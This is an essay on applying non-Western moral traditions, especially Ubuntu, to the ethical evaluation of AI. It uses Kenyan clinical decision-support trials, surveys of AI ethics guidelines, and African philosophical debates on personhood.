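# Non-Western ethical traditions in the evaluation of AI systems

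## How AI systems are judged ethically, and what "non-Western" means

Ethical evaluation of artificial intelligence means judging an AI system by moral standards, such as whether it harms the people it serves or treats some of them unfairly. Many of these standards come from institutions in Europe, North America and Australasia, and they usually prioritize individual rights, autonomy and welfare. Philosophers and health researchers have also proposed judging AI by other moral traditions, including the Southern African ethic of Ubuntu and the Confucian, Buddhist, Islamic and Indigenous traditions. The most detailed proposals concern health care, where different standards can lead to opposite judgments of the same software.

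AI Consult is an example of clinical decision support, software that gives health workers recommendations on diagnosis, triage, referral or treatment. Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, built it into its electronic medical records. While a clinician types up a visit, the tool sends the notes, without the patient's identity, to a large language model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal and advice where something looks wrong. The clinician can follow or ignore the advice.

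In two Kenyan studies, physicians rated clinicians' decisions more highly when the clinicians used AI Consult, but patients' outcomes did not measurably improve. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (mid-level practitioners who deliver much of Kenya's primary care) to work with or without the tool, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits, and the odds that they rated the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high when the clinician had the tool. "Treatment failure", which covered return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and harms such as a missed diagnosis, happened to 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of treatment failure were lower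 with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had earlier studied 39,849 visits at the same network. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of those visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, but there was no significant difference in how patients later said they felt.

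An evaluator who cares most about patient choice will look instead at what patients knew and agreed to. Patients in the trial gave written consent and learned that AI would assist clinicians, but they never saw the tool's interface and did not know whether their own clinician had it. This was good trial design, but it gave patients only a limited form of informed choice. In the earlier study, patients had signed only Penda's general consent form, which allowed research on their data with identifiers removed, and the ethics committee judged that sufficient.

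The AI Consult trial provides almost no evidence about family and community. Agweyu and colleagues measured treatment failure, the quality of the notes, prescribing, the handling of a few common conditions, and patient satisfaction. They did not measure whether relatives understood the plan or had any part in it, although 38% of the patients were under 18 and took part with a guardian's consent. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Mussie, 2026) describes research in Ethiopia on the care of older patients in which family involvement could outweigh both the patient's preferences and the practitioner's recommendation. Someone who thinks good care must work through those relationships can't tell from the trial whether AI Consult succeeded.

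### Four ways of evaluating a system

The most general kind of ethical evaluation starts from a guideline, a list of principles that a public body asks developers and users to follow. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued one for health AI in 2021. UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021) reported that its first principle is to protect human autonomy, because people must remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, published a document listing six principles for health AI, which are autonomy, well-being, transparency, accountability, equity, and responsive and sustainable AI. Reading a guideline shows which values its writers thought worth protecting and which they left out, but not whether a particular tool follows it. Guidelines also leave some terms open to interpretation.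 Mussie points out that fairness can mean equality, need, solidarity or priority for the worst-off, and a hospital can endorse "fairness" without choosing among these.

Impact assessments apply the principles to a particular system in a particular place. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a long questionnaire, written mainly for officials who buy AI systems. It puts into practice UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which 193 member states adopted. Officials first describe the system, record whether users can opt out of or challenge its output, rule out social scoring and mass surveillance, and justify using AI at all. Then, for each of the Recommendation's principles, they list the safeguards in place and the good and harm the system might do in its setting. They should start the assessment at the design stage and revisit it periodically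 after deployment.

A careful assessor can therefore catch a problem before the system reaches anyone, but the result depends on what the assessor knows and which questions are on the form. UNESCO concedes that buyers often lack the information to answer them and that the tool must be adapted to each country. According to Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*, institutions piloting the tool in Peru found that it had to accommodate systems as different as an agricultural support tool and an energy regulator's, while the pilot in Paraguay exposed gaps between the assessment and existing regulation. The published record does not cover what changed afterwards.

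A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, which anyone can use to score models easily and compare them. A value benchmark uses moral dilemmas as the questions. Benchmarks don't test how well people do when they use the model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten medical scenarios and three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The scenarios were then given to 1,298 people in the UK. Those who had help from one of the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and people using their usual methods, mostly internet search or their own knowledge, did better. Transcripts showed users leaving out symptoms, models misreading questions, and users dropping correct suggestions. Scores on medical exam questions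 about the same conditions did not predict how users would do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Newer models may well close some of the gap between how models do alone and how people do with their help, but a high score on fixed questions wouldn't show that it had closed.

Studies of a system in use, such as the Kenyan trial, can find problems that nobody would find from a desk. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed the usage logs of an earlier version of AI Consult and gathered the views of 42 staff members. They learned that the tool sometimes recommended medicines that are not available in Kenya, or departed from the national protocol on matters such as fluids for dehydration. They did not interview patients. Studies in use are slow and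 local, and the Kenyan trial was too small to detect rare harms and too short to detect slow ones. Such studies also cover only the outcomes they set out to measure. For *Between Hope and Skepticism*, interviewers asked parents and health workers in rural areas what they expected of AI in the care of chronically ill children, and the quality of relationships between families and providers came up as a condition of trust, alongside privacy and human oversight. These were expectations, not experiences of a working tool, but they suggest that researchers could study a tool's effect on relationships if they chose to ask about it.

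### The standards evaluators usually apply

A few moral theories underlie these instruments. Utilitarians hold that an action is right only if, on the available information, it promises the greatest balance of good over bad for everyone in the long run, with each person's interests counting equally. By good they usually mean pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, in a chapter of Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), thinks this has been the dominant approach to programming automated systems, partly because programmers can put numbers on it. AI Consult can be assessed this way. The trial's best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients (anywhere from 13 fewer to one more), at a model cost of about 4 US cents per patient, with spending on antibiotics down by about 15 cents. A utilitarian would add these up and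 probably keep the tool. The absence of relatives from the consultation would matter only so far as it left somebody worse off.

Kantians, who follow the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, start from the individual's capacity to reason and choose. That capacity gives each person a dignity that benefits to others cannot outweigh, so nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Individual rights express this idea in more legal terms. If a patient has a right, others have a duty to honour it even when breaking it would do somewhat more good. Metz's chapter illustrates the difference between rights and welfare with a case from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a mob will kill two innocent people unless the sheriff frames and executes one. Counting welfare seems to favour the execution, but a defender of rights rejects it. (Utilitarians answer that the lie would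 come out and weaken the courts, so the case must stipulate that nobody ever discovers it.) With AI Consult, a Kantian would ask whether patients understood that software was shaping the advice they got, and whether they could say no.

Clinicians tend to work with a less theoretical set of four principles, which the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979 and which have since become standard in teaching medical ethics: autonomy (respect the patient's informed decisions), beneficence (act for the patient's good), non-maleficence (do not harm the patient) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). The principles are not ranked, so a doctor has to weigh them when they conflict. If a family asks a doctor to keep a grave diagnosis from an elderly mother, for example, autonomy is a reason to tell her, but beneficence may be a reason not to.

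### What "Western" and "African" can mean

These standards are often called "Western", which can wrongly suggest that everyone in the West accepts them or that nobody elsewhere does. In *How the West Was One*, Metz (2014) argues that a geographical label refers to features that have long been salient in a region in a way they have tended not to be elsewhere. Baseball is American in this sense, although Cubans and Japanese play it and many Americans don't care for it. Such claims can be wrong, because they depend on how common a feature actually is in different places, not on what people associate with a word. On this account, a value is African if it has long been salient among many sub-Saharan peoples and less so in many other societies, even if some Africans don't hold it and some people elsewhere do.

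This reading weakens some sweeping contrasts. *African Philosophy of Communalism (2023)* contrasts a largely communal Africa with a predominantly individualistic West, pairing the Kenyan philosopher John Mbiti's "I am because we are" with Descartes' "I think, therefore I am". The pairing is a little unfair, because Descartes was asking what he could know for certain, not how to live. Mussie adds that feminist philosophers and care ethicists, many of them Western, have long described persons as dependent on their relationships. African and Western thought still differ in emphasis, which is all that Metz's definition requires.

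Some writers want to drop the vocabulary altogether, as Boele van Hensbroek (2021) recommends in *Please throw 'Western' and 'the West' into the colonial dustbin*. The idea of the West as a single unit is also fairly recent. *Should We Abandon the West*, a book review in The Wire, credits the nineteenth-century French philosopher Auguste Comte with first using "Occident" that way. For AI standards, the label is useful mainly as a record of origin. A Western framework is one issued by institutions in Europe, North America or Australasia, whatever individual Westerners believe. Even this definition fits the UN's documents badly. UNESCO has its headquarters in Paris, but governments from every continent adopted its Recommendation.

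The term "non-Western" is even less informative, since it groups traditions that share no founder, text or method. Ubuntu is an ethic in which a person becomes fully a person through good relationships with others. Confucian ethics, which goes back to the Chinese teacher Confucius in the sixth and fifth centuries BCE, centres on cultivating humaneness and carrying out the duties of one's roles, such as child, parent or official. Buddhists judge conduct largely by its intention and by whether it relieves or adds to suffering. Muslim scholars derive what people owe to God and one another from the Quran, the example of the Prophet Muhammad and a long practice of legal reasoning. Indigenous ethics covers the separate moral traditions of many peoples, some of which extend obligations to land, ancestors and future generations.

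All of these are traditions, or long-running bodies of moral argument and practice, which differ from public opinion. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* is a survey of 313 patients in an urban health system, of whom 92% stressed transparency and 82% stressed oversight by clinicians. Such figures show what a group of people want but give no argument that they are right. Metz denies that a majority view settles the matter, since most nineteenth-century Americans were wrong about slavery. He turns to African ethics because he thinks any long-standing tradition probably has some insight to teach outsiders. Mussie likewise treats Ubuntu as a philosophical resource and does not claim to report what Africans "really believe". Traditions also contain disagreements that a survey average would hide. For example, Etieyibo, in *African Philosophy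 in the Eyes of the West*, regards Metz's presentation of Ubuntu as a paradigm of cultural imperialism.

The separation isn't perfect, because whether a value is salient in a region is partly a question of fact, and Metz's evidence comes mostly from scholars. For his claims about African education, he read more than 65 post-war texts on higher education, and when he moves from contemporary philosophers to the peoples whose outlook informs them, he qualifies the claim with "presumably". Still, the two kinds of evidence bear on different questions. If a survey in Nairobi found that most patients preferred to see the clinician alone, that would be a strong reason not to impose family consultations on them in the name of African values. But it would not refute the argument that care goes better when families take part. Answering that argument would require other arguments or evidence about care.

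## The argument that Western frameworks leave values out

Critics say that the standards people use to judge AI systems omit values that matter outside the West. The argument has four premises:

1. Western institutions wrote most of the main AI ethics standards.
2. The content of these standards centres on the individual.
3. Other traditions hold values that the standards lack or underweight.
4. The omission makes assessments of AI systems mistaken or unjust.

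The claim about authorship is mostly true. The others hold only in weaker forms, and each form calls for a different remedy. Guideline writers can add a value that is missing, but this won't help if the value is already there and nobody measures it.

### Who wrote the standards

In the best-known count, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI. Of these, 20 came from the United States, 14 from the United Kingdom, and 19 from the European Union's institutions and other member states. Four came from Japan, one each from India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and none from any country in Africa or South America.

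Corrêa and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, more than doubled the sample and found a similar distribution. About two thirds of their 200 documents came from Western Europe, the United States and Canada, while 23 came from East Asia, seven from Latin America and one from Africa. Guidelines for health AI are fewer and come from similar places. *AI Through Ethical Lenses* (2024) analysed eight, two from intergovernmental organisations and the rest from the UK, the US, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

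These counts probably exaggerate the imbalance. Corrêa and colleagues could read only a handful of mostly European languages, and they suspect that they missed documents because they didn't know where to look. China supplied 5.5% of their sample, although Chinese researchers were already publishing more AI papers than American researchers. A search for guidelines also misses standards set in other ways. For example, 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had data protection laws, and several African governments have since published AI strategies.

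The counts are also old, since most of the 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT. Guy, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *The fragmentation of responsible AI*, studied 80 documents that were current in May 2024, most published in 2023 or later. But they chose organisations that influence AI in the UK, so their study is evidence of what recent guidelines contain, not of where the world's guidelines come from.

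The intergovernmental documents are harder to call Western. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, notes that six of the 24 experts who drafted UNESCO's Recommendation were from Africa. But WHO's health guidance acknowledges that global discussions need to give more priority to voices from poorer countries, according to *Research ethics and artificial intelligence for global health* (2024).

Western standards also reach people who had no part in writing them. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (2022) looked at 110 works by Chinese academics that referred to an ethical guideline. More than half referred to European guidelines, and only about a quarter to Chinese government guidelines.

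*Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) points out that Beauchamp and Childress, whose four principles much of AI ethics borrows, think they are describing a "common morality" that binds everyone. If they are right, a committee in Brussels can write standards that apply in Nairobi. This is a good reply to anyone who infers bias from authorship alone, but the committee may still have missed parts of the common morality or interpreted it badly. Judging that requires reading the guidelines themselves.

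### Whether the standards centre on the individual

Autonomy, which critics usually name as the typical Western value, appears in fewer than half of the documents in the best-known survey. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, privacy in 47, and freedom and autonomy in 34. Solidarity appeared in only six. That category included social security and social cohesion, so even fewer of the writers may have had anything like Ubuntu in mind.

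Solidarity is rare, but the most common principles are not especially individualistic. The justice category covered inclusion, equality, and access to AI's benefits, and beneficence covered the common good. Research on health AI shows a similar spread. *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* reviewed 673 studies against WHO's six principles and found that 49% discussed inclusiveness and equity in depth, 45% transparency, and 42% autonomy.

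The later surveys don't settle the matter, because their results depend heavily on how the researchers grouped words. Guy and colleagues counted 31 principles, and neither solidarity nor autonomy is among them. They built the list and merged terms as they read, and when a third person recoded 13 of the documents, the result matched the original 73% of the time. In a preprint of the 200-document review, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022) included solidarity in their first list of principles but not in the final 17. To get its own category, a principle had to appear more than ten times and not fit into another category, so solidarity was either too rare or absorbed into another category. Their category for autonomy covers individual choice, "the freedom to choose together", and a country's technological self-sufficiency, so a high count for it would be weak evidence of individualism.

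A better version of the claim is about how guidelines define a value, particularly who holds it. Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, argue that governance in liberal democracies mainly protects the individual's private sphere. They add that bioethicists often understand respect for autonomy as respect for one person's decision, made without undue pressure, which may not fit communities that make decisions together.

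The definitions in the surveys give this argument some support. Corrêa and colleagues drew their definition of privacy from the wording of the guidelines, describing it as the individual's right to expose oneself voluntarily and only as far as one wants. An assessor who uses that definition will ask each patient about her own data but has no reason to ask whether a village objects to what a model reveals about the village.

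This may not be a specifically Western habit. When Corrêa and colleagues sorted their documents by continent, Asia's five most common principles were the same as those of Europe and North America, except that doing good and avoiding harm replaced accountability. Asian writers may have reached a similar list independently or borrowed it, and the Chinese citations of European guidelines suggest at least some borrowing.

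Non-Western documents also differ in what they mean by ethical terms. According to the preprint, a 2018 Chinese government white paper accepted that AI could gather more information about people than they had consented to give, while an Indian strategy paper from the same year called for a mass awareness campaign so that people could consent properly. Western documents differ too. In one, fairness means that AI gives everyone economic opportunities, and in another that it does no unjust harm.

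### Whether other traditions would add anything

The strongest evidence against the claim that these values are simply left out comes from UN bodies' documents. UNESCO's Recommendation lists "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" among its values, and paragraphs 22 and 23 stress solidarity, harmony, and people's connections with each other and the natural environment. This was partly deliberate. Yilma cites Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher who helped draft the Recommendation, as saying that the group added the passage to include Ubuntu and Eastern philosophies such as Buddhism and Taoism. WHO has a principle on inclusiveness and equity. Mussie, although critical of current practice, accepts that both organisations' guidelines invoke participation, solidarity and collective well-being. Of the 16 governmental and intergovernmental documents that Guy and colleagues examined,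 15 named inclusion or diversity and 15 mentioned stakeholders. Inclusion was much less common in technology companies' documents.

Western philosophers have also developed some of the ideas that critics say the West lacks. One is relational autonomy, the idea that people govern their own lives through their relationships. Mussie traces it to feminist philosophy and care ethics, including the work of Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar. These philosophers reject the idea that a patient decides best without other people present. People learn to make choices, form goals and trust their own judgement with help from parents, friends and teachers, and some relationships damage these abilities. Some feminists go further and count a person's social position as part of autonomy itself. On their view, a wife whose husband would punish her for disagreeing lacks autonomy even if she agrees with him.

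An assessor who applies relational autonomy asks whether other people's involvement helps a person understand more and leaves her able to refuse, rather than how many people are involved. A daughter who explains a treatment to her elderly mother may make her mother more autonomous, but may make her less so by answering all the doctor's questions for her. Gwagwa and colleagues quote a similar idea from African philosophy, in which the community helps a person use her own abilities and knowledge of her circumstances to choose freely. They concede that this relational approach is not unique to Africa, but they argue for using Ubuntu partly because it would give Africans a larger place in a discussion that has mostly excluded them.

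Western AI guidelines may leave out ideas that are present in Western philosophy. Jobin and colleagues grouped the words consent, choice, self-determination, liberty and empowerment under freedom and autonomy, and a person could have all of these without anyone else's help. If the guidelines neglect relationships, they neglect part of Western ethics as well as Ubuntu.

Perhaps the standards include the right values but give some of them too little weight. Counting documents is a poor test of this, because how often a principle appears may not reflect its importance. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring weight, though among users rather than in guidelines. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between pairs of imaginary AI systems for medicine, banking or education. Each system had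 four of the eleven principles from the 2019 survey, and each person made eleven choices. The table shows their results beside the guideline counts. A higher preference score means that people were more likely to choose a system with that principle. Scores are relative to solidarity, the least popular principle, which is set at zero.

| Principle | Guidelines naming it, of 84 (Jobin and colleagues) | Users' preference score (Carroll and colleagues) |
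|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 0.155 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 0.176 |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 0.144 |
| Responsibility | 60 | 0.124 |
| Privacy | 47 | 0.226 |
| Beneficence | 41 | 0.076 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 0.049 |
| Trust | 28 | 0.150 |
| Sustainability | 14 | 0.016 |
| Dignity | 13 | 0.077 |
| Solidarity | 6 | 0 |

On these scores, replacing solidarity with privacy raised the odds that people would choose a system by about 25%, while replacing it with autonomy raised them by only 5%. So users in these four countries, much like the writers of the guidelines, cared little about solidarity, but they didn't care much about autonomy either. Privacy came first in Germany and Australia, while Chinese participants put it behind fairness and transparency.

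The survey is weak evidence about the right weights, because it had no African participants and asked people to choose as customers, which probably favours features that protect them over features that help others. Still, a critic who says that guidelines underweight solidarity needs to say what the correct weight is and why, which neither the guideline counts nor the survey can supply.

Mussie makes a narrower claim, which avoids this problem. He says that guidelines tend to list relational values as high-level principles, but that evaluators pay less attention to assessing them in their own right. For example, a hospital can endorse participation and solidarity, then test its software only for accuracy, efficiency and bias. He proposes a relational impact assessment to fill this gap.

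UNESCO's own documents seem to support his argument. Its Ethical Impact Assessment follows the Recommendation's principles, but the passage written with Ubuntu in mind, on living in interconnected societies, is listed under the values, so it has no section of its own on the form. Yilma complains that the passage states that people are interconnected without explaining what this means in any particular context, and that vagueness would make it hard to write questions about. National strategies have a similar weakness. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) found a gap between commitments to participation, diversity and inclusion and the policy choices that would put them into practice.

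One objection is that evaluators neglect nearly everything, not just relationships. Corrêa and colleagues found that most guidelines set out principles, including fairness and transparency, without any means of achieving them. Much of the world also has little evaluation of any kind, and adding relational questions to an audit form has no effect on systems that are never audited. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than twenty published outside audits or assessments of working AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in ten years, compared with hundreds of documented public-sector algorithms. They blame a lack of funding, since nobody has to pay for such audits.

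The objection applies to much of the world, but not to systems that someone evaluated carefully. Mussie's claim is about those cases, such as the AI Consult trial, which left relatives out of its measurements.

### How an omission could make an assessment mistaken

An assessment could reach the wrong verdict about a system if the assessor and the people affected use the same word for different things. Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, interviewed 14 experts in ten countries, including Kenya, Ghana, Bangladesh, Jamaica and France, and asked them to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy in their own cultural context. The experts tended to describe privacy as something that groups have, transparency as a kind of accountability that builds trust, and fairness as equal access and representation.

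Suppose a diagnostic app is equally accurate for every ethnic group in a country but runs only on recent smartphones. An assessor who defines fairness as equal accuracy will pass it, but one who defines fairness as access will fail it because most rural patients can't use it. One of the experts, from Ghana, made the related complaint that technology companies prefer to work with communities that already have smartphones, electricity and fast internet.

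Fourteen interviews can't show how common these meanings are, and asking people to define a word "based on your cultural context" invites them to look for cultural differences. Access also matters in Western ethics. Oguine and colleagues cite the 2019 guideline survey as evidence that fairness metrics encode Western liberal assumptions, but that survey was a count of principles in documents and didn't cover metrics. The interviews do show that people can agree on a list of words and still disagree about whether a system passes.

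Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, argues that the problem starts with companies' reasons for adopting AI. They want to cut costs, raise revenue and work more efficiently, and often treat ethics as an afterthought. He thinks these aims conflict with two values he finds in nearly all accounts of sub-Saharan ethics. The first is Afro-communitarianism, which makes good communal relationships central to morality. The second is a conception of dignity based on a person's capacity to take part in such relationships, rather than on reason, as in Kant.

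Segun describes two ways a system can go wrong. "Negative added values" are harms that developers introduce while concentrating on a business problem. His examples include recommendation algorithms that keep people hooked and isolated, and recruitment software that passes over good candidates from disadvantaged groups. "Absent values" are local needs and circumstances that developers did not build into the system. A health tool designed for Western hospitals might not prioritise what a rural African community needs. In October 2020 Facebook's systems flagged images of police abuse in Nigeria as false and deleted them, which silenced protesters. Segun attributes this to algorithms that Facebook designed after the 2016 American election and then used in a different setting.

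Most of these examples would trouble a Western evaluator too. A utilitarian can object to bad health care, and a defender of rights can object to censorship and discrimination. Kant would recognise even Segun's complaint that companies treat people as a means to an end. The profit motive also can't explain the faults of systems that governments or charities build.

Segun's view does make a difference in the case of isolation. Suppose a man spends his evenings with an AI companion, has stopped seeing his friends, and is content. A utilitarian sees no loss if he really is happy and nobody else minds, and a defender of individual rights has little to object to if he chose this freely. Segun thinks communal relationships are good in themselves, so he would count their loss against the system anyway. As evidence that social media isolates people, he cites a finding that young adults who use it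 are three times as likely to have depression. That is a correlation, and depressed people may use social media more, but his moral point doesn't depend on this finding.

### How an omission could be unjust

An assessment can also wrong people even if it reaches the right verdict. Critics often use the term epistemic injustice, which the British philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced for a wrong done to someone as a knower. She distinguishes two kinds. In testimonial injustice, people give a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of who she is. A software company does this if it ignores a nurse's report of errors because she works in a rural clinic. In hermeneutical injustice, people lack the shared concepts they need to make sense of their experience or explain it to others. Fricker's best-known example is women who suffered sexual harassment before there was a name for it.

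Yilma applies the concepts of testimonial and hermeneutical injustice to AI ethics, summarising the critics' case without setting out to prove it. In this account, the neglect of African values is testimonial injustice because people disregard them for coming from Africa and not for lacking merit. Yilma links hermeneutical injustice to structural barriers that keep groups out of global discussions of AI, but treats testimonial injustice as the critics' main concern. He himself concludes that Ubuntu, as scholars have so far described it, doesn't remedy the injustice.

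The charge of testimonial injustice needs more evidence than the surveys provide. They include few guidelines from Africa, but this could be because of prejudice, lack of money, or the languages the researchers could read. A critic would need cases in which people drafting a standard heard an African proposal and dismissed it because of its source. The drafting of UNESCO's Recommendation seems closer to the opposite, since the drafting group changed the text to accommodate Ubuntu. The charge is more plausible in clinics, where Mussie worries that staff will trust a model built and tested outside Africa over local clinicians' judgement or what patients say, because the model seems objective.

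Hermeneutical injustice may fit evaluation better than Yilma's emphasis suggests. Suppose a new triage tool leads clinicians to stop consulting patients' families, and a grandmother feels that the clinic no longer treats her as part of her grandson's care. The complaint form has boxes for errors, delays, privacy and discrimination, and her complaint fits none of them. The evaluation has no way to record what she knows, even though nobody has disbelieved her or acted from prejudice. Fricker would probably want more than a badly designed form before calling this an injustice, such as evidence that people like the grandmother had no say in what the form covers, and in many cases that evidence would not be hard to find.

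### Which version of the argument survives

The literal claim that these values are absent is false of the UNESCO and WHO documents, though it is true of some corporate and professional guidelines. The claim that they get little weight is more plausible, because solidarity rarely appears, but it is incomplete until someone argues that solidarity deserves more. That argument has to come from a moral theory rather than from counting documents.

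The most defensible version of the argument is Mussie's, that evaluators seldom measure relational values even when guidelines endorse them. It doesn't assume that the West is individualistic or that Africa is communal, and it is compatible with feminists in Europe having had the same idea. Evaluators could test it by adding questions about family involvement to the next trial of a tool like AI Consult and seeing whether anyone's verdict on the tool changes.

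## Ubuntu as a moral theory, and why it rejects maximising welfare

The claim that AI standards give too little weight to relationships needs a moral theory to support it, and Metz has been developing one from Ubuntu since 2007. "Ubuntu" means roughly "humanness" in the Nguni languages of Southern Africa, such as Zulu, and people usually explain it with the saying "a person is a person through other persons".

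### What the saying means

The saying can describe what people are or prescribe what they ought to do, as Metz explains in a chapter of Ukpokolo's *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017). As a description, it means that people depend on a community to be who they are. A child learns from the people around her to talk, to reason and to think of herself as somebody's daughter, and some philosophers add that she would have no self without such relationships. As a prescription, it means that people should become good by treating others well. Personhood in this sense comes in degrees. Metz (2011) notes that Southern Africans may say of someone who is hostile or indifferent to others that "he is not a person", or call him an animal. Desmond Tutu, the archbishop who led South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, explained that saying someone has ubuntu is high praise,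 because it means that they are generous, hospitable and compassionate.

Neither claim follows from the other. A con man owes his charm and his feel for other people's moods to those who brought him up, so the descriptive claim is true of him, but he has very little ubuntu because he uses both to rob pensioners. Ethical evaluation needs the prescriptive claim, because showing that people depend on their families doesn't by itself show that software ought to involve those families.

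### How far the community makes the person

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti held that the community makes someone a person. In a 1984 essay, quoted in Gyekye's *Person and community in African thought* (2002), he wrote that in African thought personhood "has to be achieved" and that people can fail at it. On this view a newborn is human but not yet a person. She becomes one by taking part in communal life and carrying out the duties of her position, so people tend to become more fully persons as they get older. Menkiti cited an Igbo proverb that an old man sees sitting down what a young man cannot see standing up. *Communitarianism in African Thought* objects that the proverb may only mean that old people see things differently.

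As further evidence, Menkiti noted that English speakers call a baby "it" and that African communities mourn a dead child with less ceremony than a dead elder. Gyekye, who was from Ghana, replies that English grammar is odd evidence for African thought, and that in his own language, Akan, the same pronoun covers a baby, an old man and a dog. He says Akan parents hold back their grief for a child because they fear that too much mourning will leave the mother infertile or drive the child too far away to be reborn. Adults who achieved little may get plain funerals too. Gyekye concludes that people acquire status and character during their lives, but not personhood, which they already have.

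Gyekye accepts that nobody chooses whether to live in a community and that people can't flourish without one. But he thinks the community only partly makes the person, because human beings also have a natural ability to reason, to tell right from wrong and to choose. A community can nurture these abilities but doesn't create them, and people can use them to question or reject its values. He calls this view moderate communitarianism, and it includes individual rights.

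The dispute is partly about words. The Akan also say "he is not a person" of someone cruel or selfish, which Gyekye takes as a judgement of the man's conduct. Kwasi Wiredu, another Ghanaian philosopher, thinks personhood does come in degrees. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* explains that, for him, every human being also has an *okra*, or soul, which brings basic dignity and unconditional rights. An adult who neglects every duty can lose standing but keeps that dignity and those rights, so Wiredu and Gyekye would both protect that adult.

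They would still have to settle who decides when an individual and the community disagree. Suppose village elders want a school's AI tutor to teach girls to defer to their brothers, and one girl objects. On a strong reading of Menkiti, she is not yet fully a person, and the elders decide what she must do to become one. Gyekye can say that she is already a person who can judge the lesson for herself.

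Philosophers still disagree about whether Menkiti or Gyekye is right. *A social ontology of ‘maximal’ persons* defends Menkiti, arguing that a community's attitudes and practices do constitute persons in social reality, much as shared acceptance turns paper into money. *The Menkiti-Gyekye conversation* criticises Menkiti for adopting a dichotomy from modern philosophy and asks whether Gyekye escapes it. Gyekye's position is the safer starting point for judging AI systems, because it lets an assessor take relationships seriously without treating the community's approval as decisive.

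### From rationality to relationality

In *From Rationality to Relationality*, Mhlambi (2020) brought the question of what makes someone a person into AI ethics, arguing that the development of AI has depended on a traditional Western view of personhood as rationality. He proposes replacing this with Ubuntu's view, which defines a person by how they relate to others. On this view, the harms that automated decisions cause are fundamentally violations of relational personhood.

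Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan. If she matters morally because of her ability to reason, she has a complaint when the software got her finances wrong or gave her no explanation she could contest. Someone who follows Mhlambi could add that the software replaced a loan officer who had known her for years, and that nobody considered the relatives who depend on her business. An assessor who also asks about these things might reach a different verdict on the software, even if its decisions are accurate and well explained.

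The diagnosis of where AI went wrong is less convincing. Engineers can build a reasoning machine without believing that reason makes someone a person. Also, not all African philosophers replace rationality with relationships. Gyekye counts rationality among a person's essential attributes and quotes Kant with approval.

Dignum's *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws a more practical lesson from Ubuntu and feminist philosophy, which is that evaluators should look at the people and institutions around a system, including who chose which decisions to automate and who gains or loses as a result. This is good advice, but a utilitarian or a defender of rights could give it too. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) makes a more distinctive argument that individuals can't fully exercise data rights alone, because one person's data affects other people.

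### Metz's principle

Metz wants a single principle that identifies what all wrong acts have in common. He collects moral judgements that people hold firmly and looks for the principle that best explains them. In Ukpokolo's collection he lists twelve of these judgements. Six are about equally common in Africa and the West, including the judgements that it is wrong to kill innocent people for money and to break a promise for a small gain. He thinks the other six are more common in Africa. For example, many Africans hold that governments should seek consensus instead of outvoting dissenters, that criminal justice should aim at reconciliation more than retribution, and that people have some duty to marry and have children.

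He then considers six principles that he finds in writing on African ethics. The most popular is that people should realise themselves by relating well to others. Metz objects that this could permit a man who needs a kidney to kill for one, since he must survive to keep relating well to others. Adding a ban on killing would fix that, but the principle would still give the wrong reason for helping people, that it makes the helper a better person. Metz prefers a principle based on Tutu's remark that social harmony is "the greatest good", and most of his later work refines that principle.

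Woodard, in *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory*, summarises the version in Metz's 2022 book. An act is right insofar as it honours people's capacity to relate communally, and wrong insofar as it fails to. Relating communally has two parts:

- **Identity** is thinking of oneself as part of a "we", enjoying the sense of belonging, and working with the others towards shared goals.
- **Solidarity** is paying attention to others, sympathising with them, and acting to improve their lives out of care for them.

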